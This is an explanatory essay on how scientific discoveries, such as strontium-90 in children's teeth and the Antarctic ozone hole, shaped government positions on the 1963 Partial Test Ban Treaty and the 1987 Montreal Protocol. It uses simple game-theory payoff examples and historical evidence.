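# How scientific discoveries changed government positions on nuclear, ozone and climate agreements

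## How scientific evidence can change what a government gains from an agreement

Governments join international agreements limiting weapons, chemicals and emissions when they expect to do better with the agreement than without it. Scientific findings can change that expectation. From the 1950s onward, researchers found radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in children's teeth, discovered a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, calculated that soot from burning cities could cool the planet after a nuclear war, and established that human activity was warming the climate and making some heat waves and floods worse. Treaties followed several of these discoveries within a few years, while others did not change much in what governments did.

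Governments may sign a treaty after a discovery for reasons that have little to do with it. Industry may have found a cheap substitute in the meantime, or a new president may have wanted a deal anyway. Any explanation has to start with what each government wanted before the discovery, which we can describe using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

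### Terms

A payoff is what a government expects to gain or lose from an outcome. Officials can misjudge the harm their country faces, and a discovery does not change their estimate if they do not believe it. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Information as Influence* (2002) that people change their decisions in response to a scientific assessment when they consider it credible, legitimate and relevant to them.

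A ranking is the order in which a government prefers the possible outcomes. When two states each decide whether to restrain themselves, each ranks four outcomes: joint restraint, restraint by the other state only, restraint by itself only, and no restraint. A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than the next, but this spares the analyst from comparing sums of money between rich and poor countries. Two states' rankings can combine in 144 distinct ways if neither state is indifferent between any two outcomes. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy*, judged 25 of these combinations potentially relevant to climate negotiations.

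Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a group member is tempted to free ride when it benefits mainly from what the others contribute, would probably give up more by contributing than it got back, and has little influence on what the others do. The entry gives climate change as an example among nations.

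Governments often reach binding limits in two steps. They first adopt a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims and procedures, and then a protocol, a later treaty under it that sets specific limits. States use this approach mainly in international environmental law, as Matz-Lück (2009) observed in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*. They adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and its Montreal Protocol in 1987, then the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997. This approach lets governments sign early, while the evidence is thin, without giving up much. A signature on a convention is therefore weak evidence that a government has come to prefer restraint.

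Attribution means establishing how far a particular human activity caused an observed change or event. Measurements can show that the ozone layer is thinning, but a government has reason to limit CFCs only once researchers have attributed the thinning to these industrial chemicals, which release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere.

### Two states and a costly cut

Suppose two identical states pollute the air they share. Cutting pollution costs a state 10, and each state's cut spares both states 6 in harm. If both cut, each pays 10 and avoids 12 in harm, a gain of 2. If only one cuts, it pays 10 and avoids 6, a loss of 4, while the other, the free rider, gains 6 at no cost. If neither cuts, both stay at 0.

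| Case | Both cut | Free riding | Neither cuts | Cutting alone | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cut spares 6 | +2 | +6 | 0 | −4 | Neither cuts |
| Each cut spares 9 | +8 | +9 | 0 | −1 | Neither cuts |
| Each cut spares 12 | +14 | +12 | 0 | +2 | Both cut |
| Each cut spares 6, and two cuts prevent a disaster costing 20 | +22 | +6 | 0 | −4 | Both cut, or neither |

In the case of 6, each government does better by holding back, whatever its neighbor does. If the neighbor does not cut, cutting means −4 and holding back means 0. If the neighbor does cut, cutting means +2 and holding back means +6. Both governments therefore hold back and end at 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better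 off if both stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion. Better intelligence about the neighbor's intentions would therefore not change it. Neither would a bare promise, because a state can still take the +6 after the neighbor has kept its word. A treaty helps only if it adds something not already counted in the payoffs, such as trade sanctions against states that break it.

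Suppose researchers then discover that the pollution is 50% more harmful, so that each cut spares each country 9. Joint restraint is now worth four times as much as before, and a minister would be right to call the problem far more serious than anyone had thought. But the ranking of each government's options is unchanged, because free riding (+9) still beats joint restraint (+8) and doing nothing (0) still beats cutting alone (−1).

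When each cut spares each state 12 in harm, more than the 10 it costs to make, each state will cut whatever the other does. The same is true of any value above 10. Between 5 and 10, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Neither will cut on its own, but both prefer joint restraint to none because two cuts together spare each state more than 10. Bad news that moves the estimate within that range doesn't change either government's position. Below 5, a government would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty. A finding that raised the estimate from 4 to 6 would therefore give both governments a reason to want an enforceable agreement, although neither would cut voluntarily.

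The United States was in something like the position of the states at 12 when it negotiated over CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol alone would bring the country benefits of $1,373 billion, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. If the other parties also carried it out, the benefits would rise to $3,575 billion for the same cost. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concluded from these figures that the protocol had not presented a prisoner's dilemma. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts more than doubled its benefits and some of those countries would have cut less, or not at all, without one. The estimates depend on projections of skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look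 desirable. But a payoff here is a government's own estimate, and he knew of no systematic analysis from those years that reached the opposite conclusion. In some of the most influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, the United States lost on balance even if every party complied, which corresponds to a figure below 5 in the example.

Evidence can also show that the harm takes a different form. Suppose each cut is again worth 6 to each state, but researchers find a threshold beyond which the harm from pollution rises abruptly. Crossing it would lower each state's payoff by 20, and only two cuts will prevent that. Measured against no restraint, only the payoff from joint restraint changes, rising from +2 to +22. Each state now prefers to cut if it expects its neighbor to cut, since 22 is more than 6, but still prefers not to cut if it expects its neighbor not to, since 0 is more than −4.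 A situation with these preferences is called an assurance game.

A disaster much smaller than 20 would be enough. A loss of 5 to each state would raise the value of joint restraint to +7, just above free riding at +6. Yet worse news can easily have less effect on preferences. The earlier discovery, which raised the harm spared from 6 to 9, added more than 5 to the value of joint restraint but changed no state's preference.

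DeCanio and Fremstad applied this reasoning to the climate. They argued that if governments believed warming carried a serious risk of catastrophe, even great powers preoccupied with their rivalry would be in an assurance game, and that the main obstacle to agreement may be that leading governments have not grasped the danger. This argument depends on how well the threshold for catastrophe is known. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) showed mathematically that treaties can easily coordinate states to avoid crossing a known threshold when avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, but that this coordination normally collapses when states are unsure where the threshold lies. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

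Both governments also have to accept the finding. If only one believes in the disaster, the other still does better by holding back, and the believer, foreseeing this, holds back too. This is why joint bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) matter. The IPCC assesses published research, and governments approve its summaries line by line, so rival governments at least start from the same text.

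### What a finding can alter

New evidence most obviously changes the estimated size of the harm, but the example shows why this often has less effect than hoped. Evidence about probability works in a similar way. If a government weighs losses by their likelihood, avoiding a one-in-ten chance of the 20-point disaster is worth 2, which raises joint restraint to +4, still below free riding. At three chances in ten, avoiding the risk is worth 6, which raises joint restraint to +8. Joint restraint is then better than free riding, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

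Doubt about the cause of the damage also lowers the payoff. Suppose a cut would prevent 12 units of damage if pollution is the cause and none if the cause is natural, and officials think the two equally likely. They will value the cut at 6 and refuse to make it. If scientists then show that pollution is the cause, the cut is worth the full 12, and a government gains from making it even if no other country does. The estimate of the damage itself hasn't changed. Timing matters too, because governments tend to give distant harm less weight than present harm. Officials who count harm to the next generation at half its value will also value the cut at 6, until someone shows that the damage will arrive within their own term of office.

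Unlike the two states in the example, real states seldom suffer equally. A state that expects little harm may join only in return for a side payment of money or technology.

Evidence about the last item, the cost of restraint, usually comes from engineers and chemists. If a substitute lowers the cost of a cut from 10 to 5 while the harm spared stays at 6, a government gains 1 by cutting alone. This ends the dilemma, which a 50% increase in the harm could not do. All of these quantities can also move the other way, so a later study that finds the harm smaller or the threshold further off can remove a reason for restraint that an earlier one supplied.

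### How to tell whether a finding moved a government

*NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) holds that a non-governmental organization has had influence when it intentionally passes on information that alters negotiators' behavior. This standard also works for scientists, but showing that a report reached the negotiations is not enough to meet it. *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) recommends the "straightforward but painstaking" technique of tracing what the experts believed and whom they persuaded at various points in time, identifying the credible alternatives that their influence closed off, and comparing countries where they were active with countries where they were not.

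To judge whether a finding changed what a government wanted, historians first compare its position before and after the finding. If the government was already demanding the limit that it later signed, the finding did not create the demand. Historians then check internal records, because governments give the reasons that sound best in public speeches. In the Reagan administration, the budget office and the EPA disagreed sharply over CFC controls until a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers put the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far above the cost of the controls. A participant described the study as a major break in the dispute. Such testimony is valuable but needs checking, since officials may exaggerate their own part in events. For this reason, Downie, in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, compared his interviews about the climate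 diplomacy of the Clinton years with colleagues' accounts and with archives.

Treaty terms can also help show whether a scientific finding persuaded a government. If it did, the government should push for limits on the substance in question, of roughly the size the science implies. But bargaining also shapes the terms, which makes this check less clear. The 50% cut in the Montreal Protocol was a compromise between an American proposal of 95% and a European offer of a freeze, according to Sunstein, although calculations that a 50% cut would keep ozone loss small also supported it.

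Evidence varies in how strongly it can support or rule out an explanation. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) uses the term "hoop test" for a test that an explanation must pass to survive, though passing does not prove it. Dates often provide such tests. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, the severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each southern spring. The published discovery therefore cannot explain the convention, but it may help explain the 1987 protocol. A "smoking gun" would be a cabinet paper in which ministers changed their instructions to negotiators and gave the finding as their reason. Such a paper would strongly support the explanation, but failing to find one proves little because ministers do not always write their reasons down. Heavy press coverage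 in the month of a decision is a "straw in the wind," which is weaker evidence than either.

Collier added in 2019 that rival explanations can be true at the same time. The chemical company DuPont came to support an international freeze on CFC emissions in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole and progress on substitutes. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, and both developments would have given it reason to support a freeze. A government can also change its position without new evidence about the harm and without changing its ranking of the possible outcomes. In an assurance game, it may start to cut emissions simply because its neighbor has made a believable pledge. In a prisoner's dilemma, it may sign because the treaty now includes sanctions or a side payment.

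### Findings and agreements by date

| Subject | Finding | Related agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive fallout | 1961: first results of an American survey of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in baby teeth | 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| Nuclear winter, a prolonged cooling from the soot of burned cities | 1983: first detailed calculations | 1987: treaty on intermediate-range missiles; 1991: START treaty on long-range weapons |
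| Antarctic ozone | 1985: discovery of the ozone hole | 1987: Montreal Protocol |
| Ozone beyond Antarctica | 1988: report of the Ozone Trends Panel | 1990: London agreement to phase out CFCs |
| Human influence on climate | 1995: IPCC's second assessment | 1997: Kyoto Protocol |
| Later climate assessments | 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23: IPCC's third to sixth assessments | 2015: Paris Agreement |
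| Extreme weather | 2004: first study attributing part of the risk of a single heat wave to human activity | 2022: decision to create a fund for loss and damage, the harm that emission cuts and adaptation did not prevent |

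## Radioactive fallout and the test ban treaty of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive (2003), an American research institute. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space. The treaty did little to restrain the development of weapons because it allowed underground tests, which the three countries conducted for decades. Research on fallout, the radioactive dust from atmospheric explosions, was one of several reasons the governments wanted a ban, though popular accounts give it much of the credit.

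### How strontium-90 reaches children's teeth

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere throws radioactive dust high into the air, and wind and rain bring it down over months or years, often thousands of miles away. The dust contains strontium-90. Experts usually expected this to be the first fallout hazard to become serious in places far from the explosion, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1957). Strontium-90 settles on pasture, cows eat it with the grass, and it passes into their milk. Because strontium behaves much like calcium in the body, it ends up in bones and teeth. Its radioactivity takes 28 years to fall by half.

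Unlike bone, the crown of a tooth does not replace its minerals over time, so it keeps a permanent record of the strontium-90 in a child's diet while the tooth was forming, as Rosenthal explained in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. Rosenthal ran the laboratory analyses for a large survey of teeth in St. Louis, Missouri. He found that the strontium-90 per gram of calcium in a tooth was proportional to the amount in local milk. The front baby teeth of bottle-fed children had 0.63 times as much as the milk.

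This figure agrees with what biologists knew about how the teeth form. About 32% of the crown of a front baby tooth forms before birth. The mother's whole diet contains about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk does, but her body passes strontium to the fetus only 18% as readily as calcium, so this part contributes 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18, or 0.09. The other 68% forms after birth, when a bottle-fed infant takes up strontium about 80% as readily as calcium, and contributes 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54. So anyone who knew how much strontium-90 was in the milk could estimate how much was in the children.

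### Castle Bravo and the first UN report

Fallout became an international issue in March 1954, when the United States conducted Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly double what its designers had expected. Military analysts concluded that the fallout had endangered human life across some 5,000 square miles. It reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death.

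Two months later President Eisenhower told his National Security Council that accepting a pause in testing would put the Soviets in a difficult position. He was also worried about his country's reputation, complaining that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

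In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee of 15 nations to study radiation. Its first report, made public in August 1958, concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm and that ending nuclear explosions would benefit human health. The committee admitted that it might be underestimating or exaggerating the danger of low doses. In the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a cable about the drafting of the report, American diplomats passed on tentative worst-case figures for continued testing, which ranged from 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukemia a year and from 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects.

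The committee's votes, listed in the New Zealand Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, show that agreement about the cause of contamination did little to settle whether testing should stop. The United States supported an Indian proposal to name nuclear tests as the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination at the time. But it also voted with the majority that defeated, by ten votes to three, a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to testing.

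### The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an international census of radiation in baby teeth, and that December a committee of scientists and citizens in St. Louis took up the idea. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries, drugstores and Scout groups, and families and dentists sent in teeth. According to Washington University's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, the project gathered almost 15,000 teeth in its first year under the physician Louise Reiss, and almost 300,000 by 1970. The researchers sorted the teeth by type and year of birth and measured the radiation in pooled samples.

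The results they published before the treaty covered children born from 1949 to 1957. Rytomaa recounted in *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* that strontium-90 rose over those years from 0.18 to 2.56 picocuries per gram of calcium, a fourteenfold increase. (A picocurie is about two atomic decays a minute.) Rytomaa's own measurements in Finland made the link to testing especially clear. The level rose to 2.6 in children born in 1958, stayed there for two or three years while the three powers paused their tests, and reached 6.8 in children born in 1963, after testing had resumed.

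The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports the survey's larger and better-known figure, that St. Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This finding cannot have influenced the treaty, because children start losing their front teeth at about six, and nobody could have measured the shed teeth of a child born in 1963 until about 1969. In December 1970 Rytomaa still knew of no other published values for children born in 1963 or later.

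The researchers measured the children's exposure but did not track whether they fell ill. The negotiators of 1963 had strong evidence of where the strontium-90 came from but much weaker evidence of the harm it did. Years after the treaty, Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such doses as unknown. In 2001, American government health researchers tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, an estimate the negotiators did not have.

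### From the Geneva experts to the moratorium

The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since 1955, at first as part of a plan that would also have closed American bases abroad. In those years Eisenhower would negotiate a ban only as part of a larger package that also ended the production of nuclear material for weapons, according to TIME's *A Test-Ban Primer*. The Soviet Union increased the pressure on 31 March 1958 by announcing, just after it finished a large series of tests, that it would stop testing if others did.

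Eisenhower's scientific advisers gave him a reason unrelated to fallout to accept a test ban. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told him that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon, so a ban would preserve its lead. Britain was behind, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted American weapon designs. Eisenhower secured British participation in a testing pause by agreeing to supply design information, which in game theory is called a side payment.

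The remaining obstacle was the risk of cheating, so scientists from both sides met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out whether they could detect secret tests. Scoville described the bargaining in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers. The Western delegates first calculated that monitoring underground tests as small as one kiloton worldwide would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. Both sides then agreed to design the network for explosions of five kilotons or more, and the Soviets accepted the Western estimate of 160 to 170 stations. This network could detect and identify atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton from their sound, radio signals and debris. For underground tests, inspectors might still have to visit the sites of up to 100 tremors a year, because an explosion and an earthquake can look alike on a seismograph.

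The next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding that it was technically possible to supervise a ban. He offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a treaty would begin. The pause lasted almost three years. The St. Louis survey had not begun when he made the offer, so it could not have prompted the pause.

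In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced new data that made underground tests look much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but secrecy hid the error for several years. An American scientist also calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an enormous cavern. After a briefing that July, Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. The effect of this partly mistaken evidence on American policy is easier to trace in the records than the effect of earlier research on strontium-90.

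### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

Eisenhower had already offered, in April 1959, to begin by banning only atmospheric tests. The Soviets refused and insisted on banning all tests. In 1960 the United States and Britain proposed 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would allow three. By early 1963 the Western governments were asking for eight to ten, and President Kennedy had privately authorized his negotiator to settle for five. The Soviets would accept no more than two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, feared that inspectors would discover how weak his forces were.

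The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Within days, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it. Kennedy resumed underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April.

| Period | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1953–1958 | 231 in the atmosphere by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
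| Late 1958 to August 1961 | No full-scale tests by those three; France's first in February 1960 |
| 1962 | A record 178 by the four powers, in all environments |
| After the 1963 treaty | None in the atmosphere by the three original parties; 50 by France until 1974 and 23 by China until 1980; underground tests by the superpowers for three more decades |

On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a test ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text within ten days of starting talks (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*).

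Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the dispute over inspectors, since each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Moving tests underground would also prevent most of the fallout, because a deep explosion traps most of its debris in the rock. Containment sometimes failed, as in 1970, when an American underground test called Baneberry sent up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

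The treaty let weapons development continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States ahead, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty. Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

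### Cuba, China and the inspectors

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both more eager to reduce tensions. This may explain why both leaders wanted some kind of agreement in 1963, but it does not explain the terms. The United States and Britain had already offered a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space on 27 August 1962, and Khrushchev refused it both then and for more than seven months after the crisis.

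Fear that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons had a stronger and longer influence. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that the world might have 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. He worried most about China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany. This fear was also an argument for banning underground tests. Macmillan had pointed out in 1959 that any permitted testing would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers, and in 1963 some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would stop any country from acquiring weapons but thought it worth trying.

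Khrushchev's quarrel with China fits the timing of his reversal better. Soviet and Chinese officials held bitter talks in the same weeks as the test ban negotiations. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject." If Harriman was right, public alarm about fallout helped make the treaty useful to Khrushchev, whatever he himself thought about strontium-90.

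The most direct reason the ban was only partial was the limits of verification. By 1963 Kennedy's government preferred a total ban with inspections to a partial ban, and a partial ban to none. Khrushchev wanted a total ban with few or no inspections, and preferred no treaty to one that admitted as many inspectors as the West required. Once he dropped his objection to a partial ban, it became the only available treaty that both governments preferred to none.

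Governments wanted to stop atmospheric tests because fallout had made them unpopular at home and abroad, even though the tests were useful to the military and underground tests cost more. In 1962 Kennedy asked for a test in Nevada to come last in its series because photographers might capture the mushroom cloud. When he presented the treaty to the public, he listed an end to radioactive contamination among its four benefits, and the parties also stated this aim in the treaty.

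Washington University credits the survey's early results with helping to persuade Kennedy to negotiate. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, credits the UN committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 with providing the scientific basis for the treaty. The first St. Louis results appeared early enough that they could have had some influence on Kennedy, but Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban more than two years before then. The survey more plausibly helped after the signing, when the physician Eric Reiss presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

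### What the evidence changed

Fallout research, along with the public alarm that followed Castle Bravo, made testing in the atmosphere less attractive than testing underground. But it did not lead either superpower to prefer a halt to weapons development or to give up atmospheric tests unilaterally. The Soviet pledge of 1958 and Kennedy's pledge of June 1963 both depended on others' restraint. In 1961 and 1962, both governments returned to atmospheric testing even though the UN committee had already issued its warnings. Their behavior in 1963 was closer to an assurance game, in which each would stay out of the atmosphere as long as the other did. Even then, the United States kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests until 1993, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion.

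The fallout research alone could hardly have led to more than a partial ban. Unlike later findings on the climatic effects of nuclear war, it concerned the harm from testing weapons, and moving the tests underground prevented most of that harm without reducing anyone's arsenal. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell rapidly between 1964 and 1967. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened public pressure for a total ban by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Governments did not complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996.

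## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol of 1987

When governments agreed in September 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, they had less evidence than when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Before the test ban, researchers had measured fallout in milk and in children's teeth. Chemists had predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, but by 1987 nobody had proved that they had. British scientists had since discovered the ozone hole, but its cause was still uncertain. Participants and historians disagree about whether the discovery helped persuade governments to sign.

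### The 1974 hypothesis

Ozone is a gas whose molecules have three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. CFCs, which date from the 1930s, seemed ideal for industry because they were cheap, nontoxic, nonflammable and very stable. Companies put them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

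In 1973 two American scientists who were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets theorized that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades, though scientists believed that very little chlorine was there. A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recounted this history to the US Senate. He had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations. The process that Molina and Rowland proposed has four steps:

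1. CFCs neither break down in the lower atmosphere nor wash out in rain, so they slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. A loose oxygen atom then pulls that oxygen away and frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

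The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for 75 to 100 years, so each year's emissions would do damage for generations.

The hypothesis implied a slow global loss of ozone, about 1% per decade in models, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). Ozone varies so much naturally that scientists did not expect to detect such a change for a decade or longer.

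### What governments wanted before 1985

American consumers began to avoid CFC spray cans soon after news of the hypothesis spread, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) shows that aerosols fell from about half of American CFC use in 1974 to about 5% by the mid-1980s. Other large CFC-producing countries took less action.

| Government | Before 1985 | Early 1987 |
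|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned most CFC aerosols; from 1983, pressed for international controls | Wanted a freeze, then cuts of up to 95% |
| European Community | Cut aerosol use by 30% from its 1976 level and capped production capacity; opposed international controls | Offered a freeze on the two main CFCs; opposed a second round of cuts |
| Japan | Reduced aerosol use and discouraged new capacity; opposed international controls | Wanted to cover only the two main CFCs; opposed a second round of cuts |
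| Soviet Union | Opposed international controls; published no production figures | Wanted to cover only the two main CFCs; opposed a second round of cuts |

Much of the disagreement before 1985 arose because the United States had already given up most CFC aerosols and the Europeans had not. The United States would have lost almost nothing if other countries had to do the same, while the Europeans would have had to change their products. Benedick says the European position rested largely on the claims of a few chemical companies, but he negotiated against the Europeans and is not a neutral judge of their motives.

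This explanation does not account for why the United States government had become more ambitious since 1983 and, by the end of 1986, wanted to cut CFCs by up to 95%. Even without aerosols, Americans used 0.91 kilograms of the two main CFCs per person, compared with 0.81 in the European Community and 0.48 in Japan. A cut that large would affect refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, all uses that American industry had not given up.

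When scientists announced the ozone hole, governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention, which obliged its parties mainly to cooperate on research. Governments also agreed in 1985 to resume talks on a protocol and to aim to finish within two years, so their plan for a treaty in about 1987 did not depend on the ozone hole.

### The measurements at Halley Bay

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and had to work through a backlog of handwritten ozone readings. He recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that he planned to show some of them at an open day, to reassure visitors that spray cans were harmless. He expected the latest figures to match those from a decade earlier, but they were lower.

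The readings came from a ground-based Dobson spectrophotometer at the Halley Bay station. The instrument compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The fainter the first is relative to the second, the more ozone lies overhead. Scientists give the result in Dobson units, 100 of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at sea-level pressure.

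In October 1983 the ozone over Halley Bay fell below 200 Dobson units for the first time. By 1984 the spring ozone layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI. Benedick puts the loss at about 40% since the 1960s. The ozone recovered late each spring, but the losses had been growing since the late 1970s.

In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that scientists had often treated models of the atmosphere at 30° north as if they described the whole planet. They attributed the Antarctic loss to chlorine from CFCs acting in extreme cold. Farman, who led the work, also argued that winds and temperatures over the station had not shifted while the ozone fell, which was evidence against a change in air circulation as the cause.

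Other scientists still thought the cause might be the solar cycle or air containing little ozone rising from below. Nobody had predicted anything like the hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone, but once it crossed a threshold of about two parts per billion, the ozone collapsed each spring.

### Did NASA's software discard the data?

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at NASA, reject the well-known story that the agency's satellite had been recording the hole for years but its software automatically threw away readings that looked too low. Benedick repeated that story to the Senate in 2005.

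NASA's program calculated ozone by comparing each measurement with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably calculate values far outside this range, so it flagged them as doubtful but kept them. Processing ran about nine months late, and the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until June 1984. Within hours, the team noticed the large number of flagged readings.

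The team then looked for ground measurements to check the satellite readings. The South Pole station had reported normal ozone for the same month, about twice the satellite's figure. Those readings were wrong, apparently because of an operator's error, and the station's scientists later retracted them. Correct readings from the following spring reached NASA in October 1984 and matched the satellite's. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference. It presented the first map of the hole there in August 1985, after Farman and his colleagues had published their findings.

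Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the documents support them. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) includes the 1984 summary and an October 1983 letter in which the British group asked NASA whether satellites could confirm its low readings. The letter went to a center that launched balloons and rockets, and there is no sign that anyone there passed it on to the satellite team.

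### Did the hole influence the negotiators?

Benedick maintained that the negotiators deliberately ignored the hole because no theory explained it. The policy scholar Edward Parson concluded that all records of the talks, and of the scientific advice to them, are consistent with this claim. Grevsmühl and Briday (2023) explain in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* that basing the case on Antarctica could have put the whole negotiation at risk if researchers had then produced contradictory evidence.

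American officials were just as cautious among themselves. In a background paper for a May 1987 cabinet meeting, preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), they wrote that the cause of the hole was "not established" and that observations fitted the chlorine hypothesis without proving it. They also reported that ground stations worldwide had found no trend in ozone since 1960, while satellites showed a decline that might be due to a drifting sensor or a volcanic eruption.

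Grevsmühl and Briday show that negotiators learned of the ozone hole through pictures. NASA turned its measurements into colored maps that showed the hole covering all of Antarctica. The New York Times printed one in November 1985, and others appeared in Senate hearings and in the international scientific assessment of 1986. An American television documentary featured the maps in February 1987 and aired in Britain on 3 September, less than two weeks before the signing of the Protocol.

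Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the assessment, also showed the pictures to delegates in Montreal. One delegate compared their effect to that of a remark a judge tells the jury to disregard: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

This is good evidence that delegates saw the hole but weaker evidence that it changed what their governments wanted. Grevsmühl and Briday consider the images' influence important but impossible to quantify, and they found that only a handful circulated before the signing. Watson recalled that the images especially impressed the European delegates, but he may have overrated their effect because he had chosen to show them. Bhartia and McPeters, whose team produced the first map, had reason to claim credit for the treaty, but they wrote that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing. They were sure, however, that it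 later helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out.

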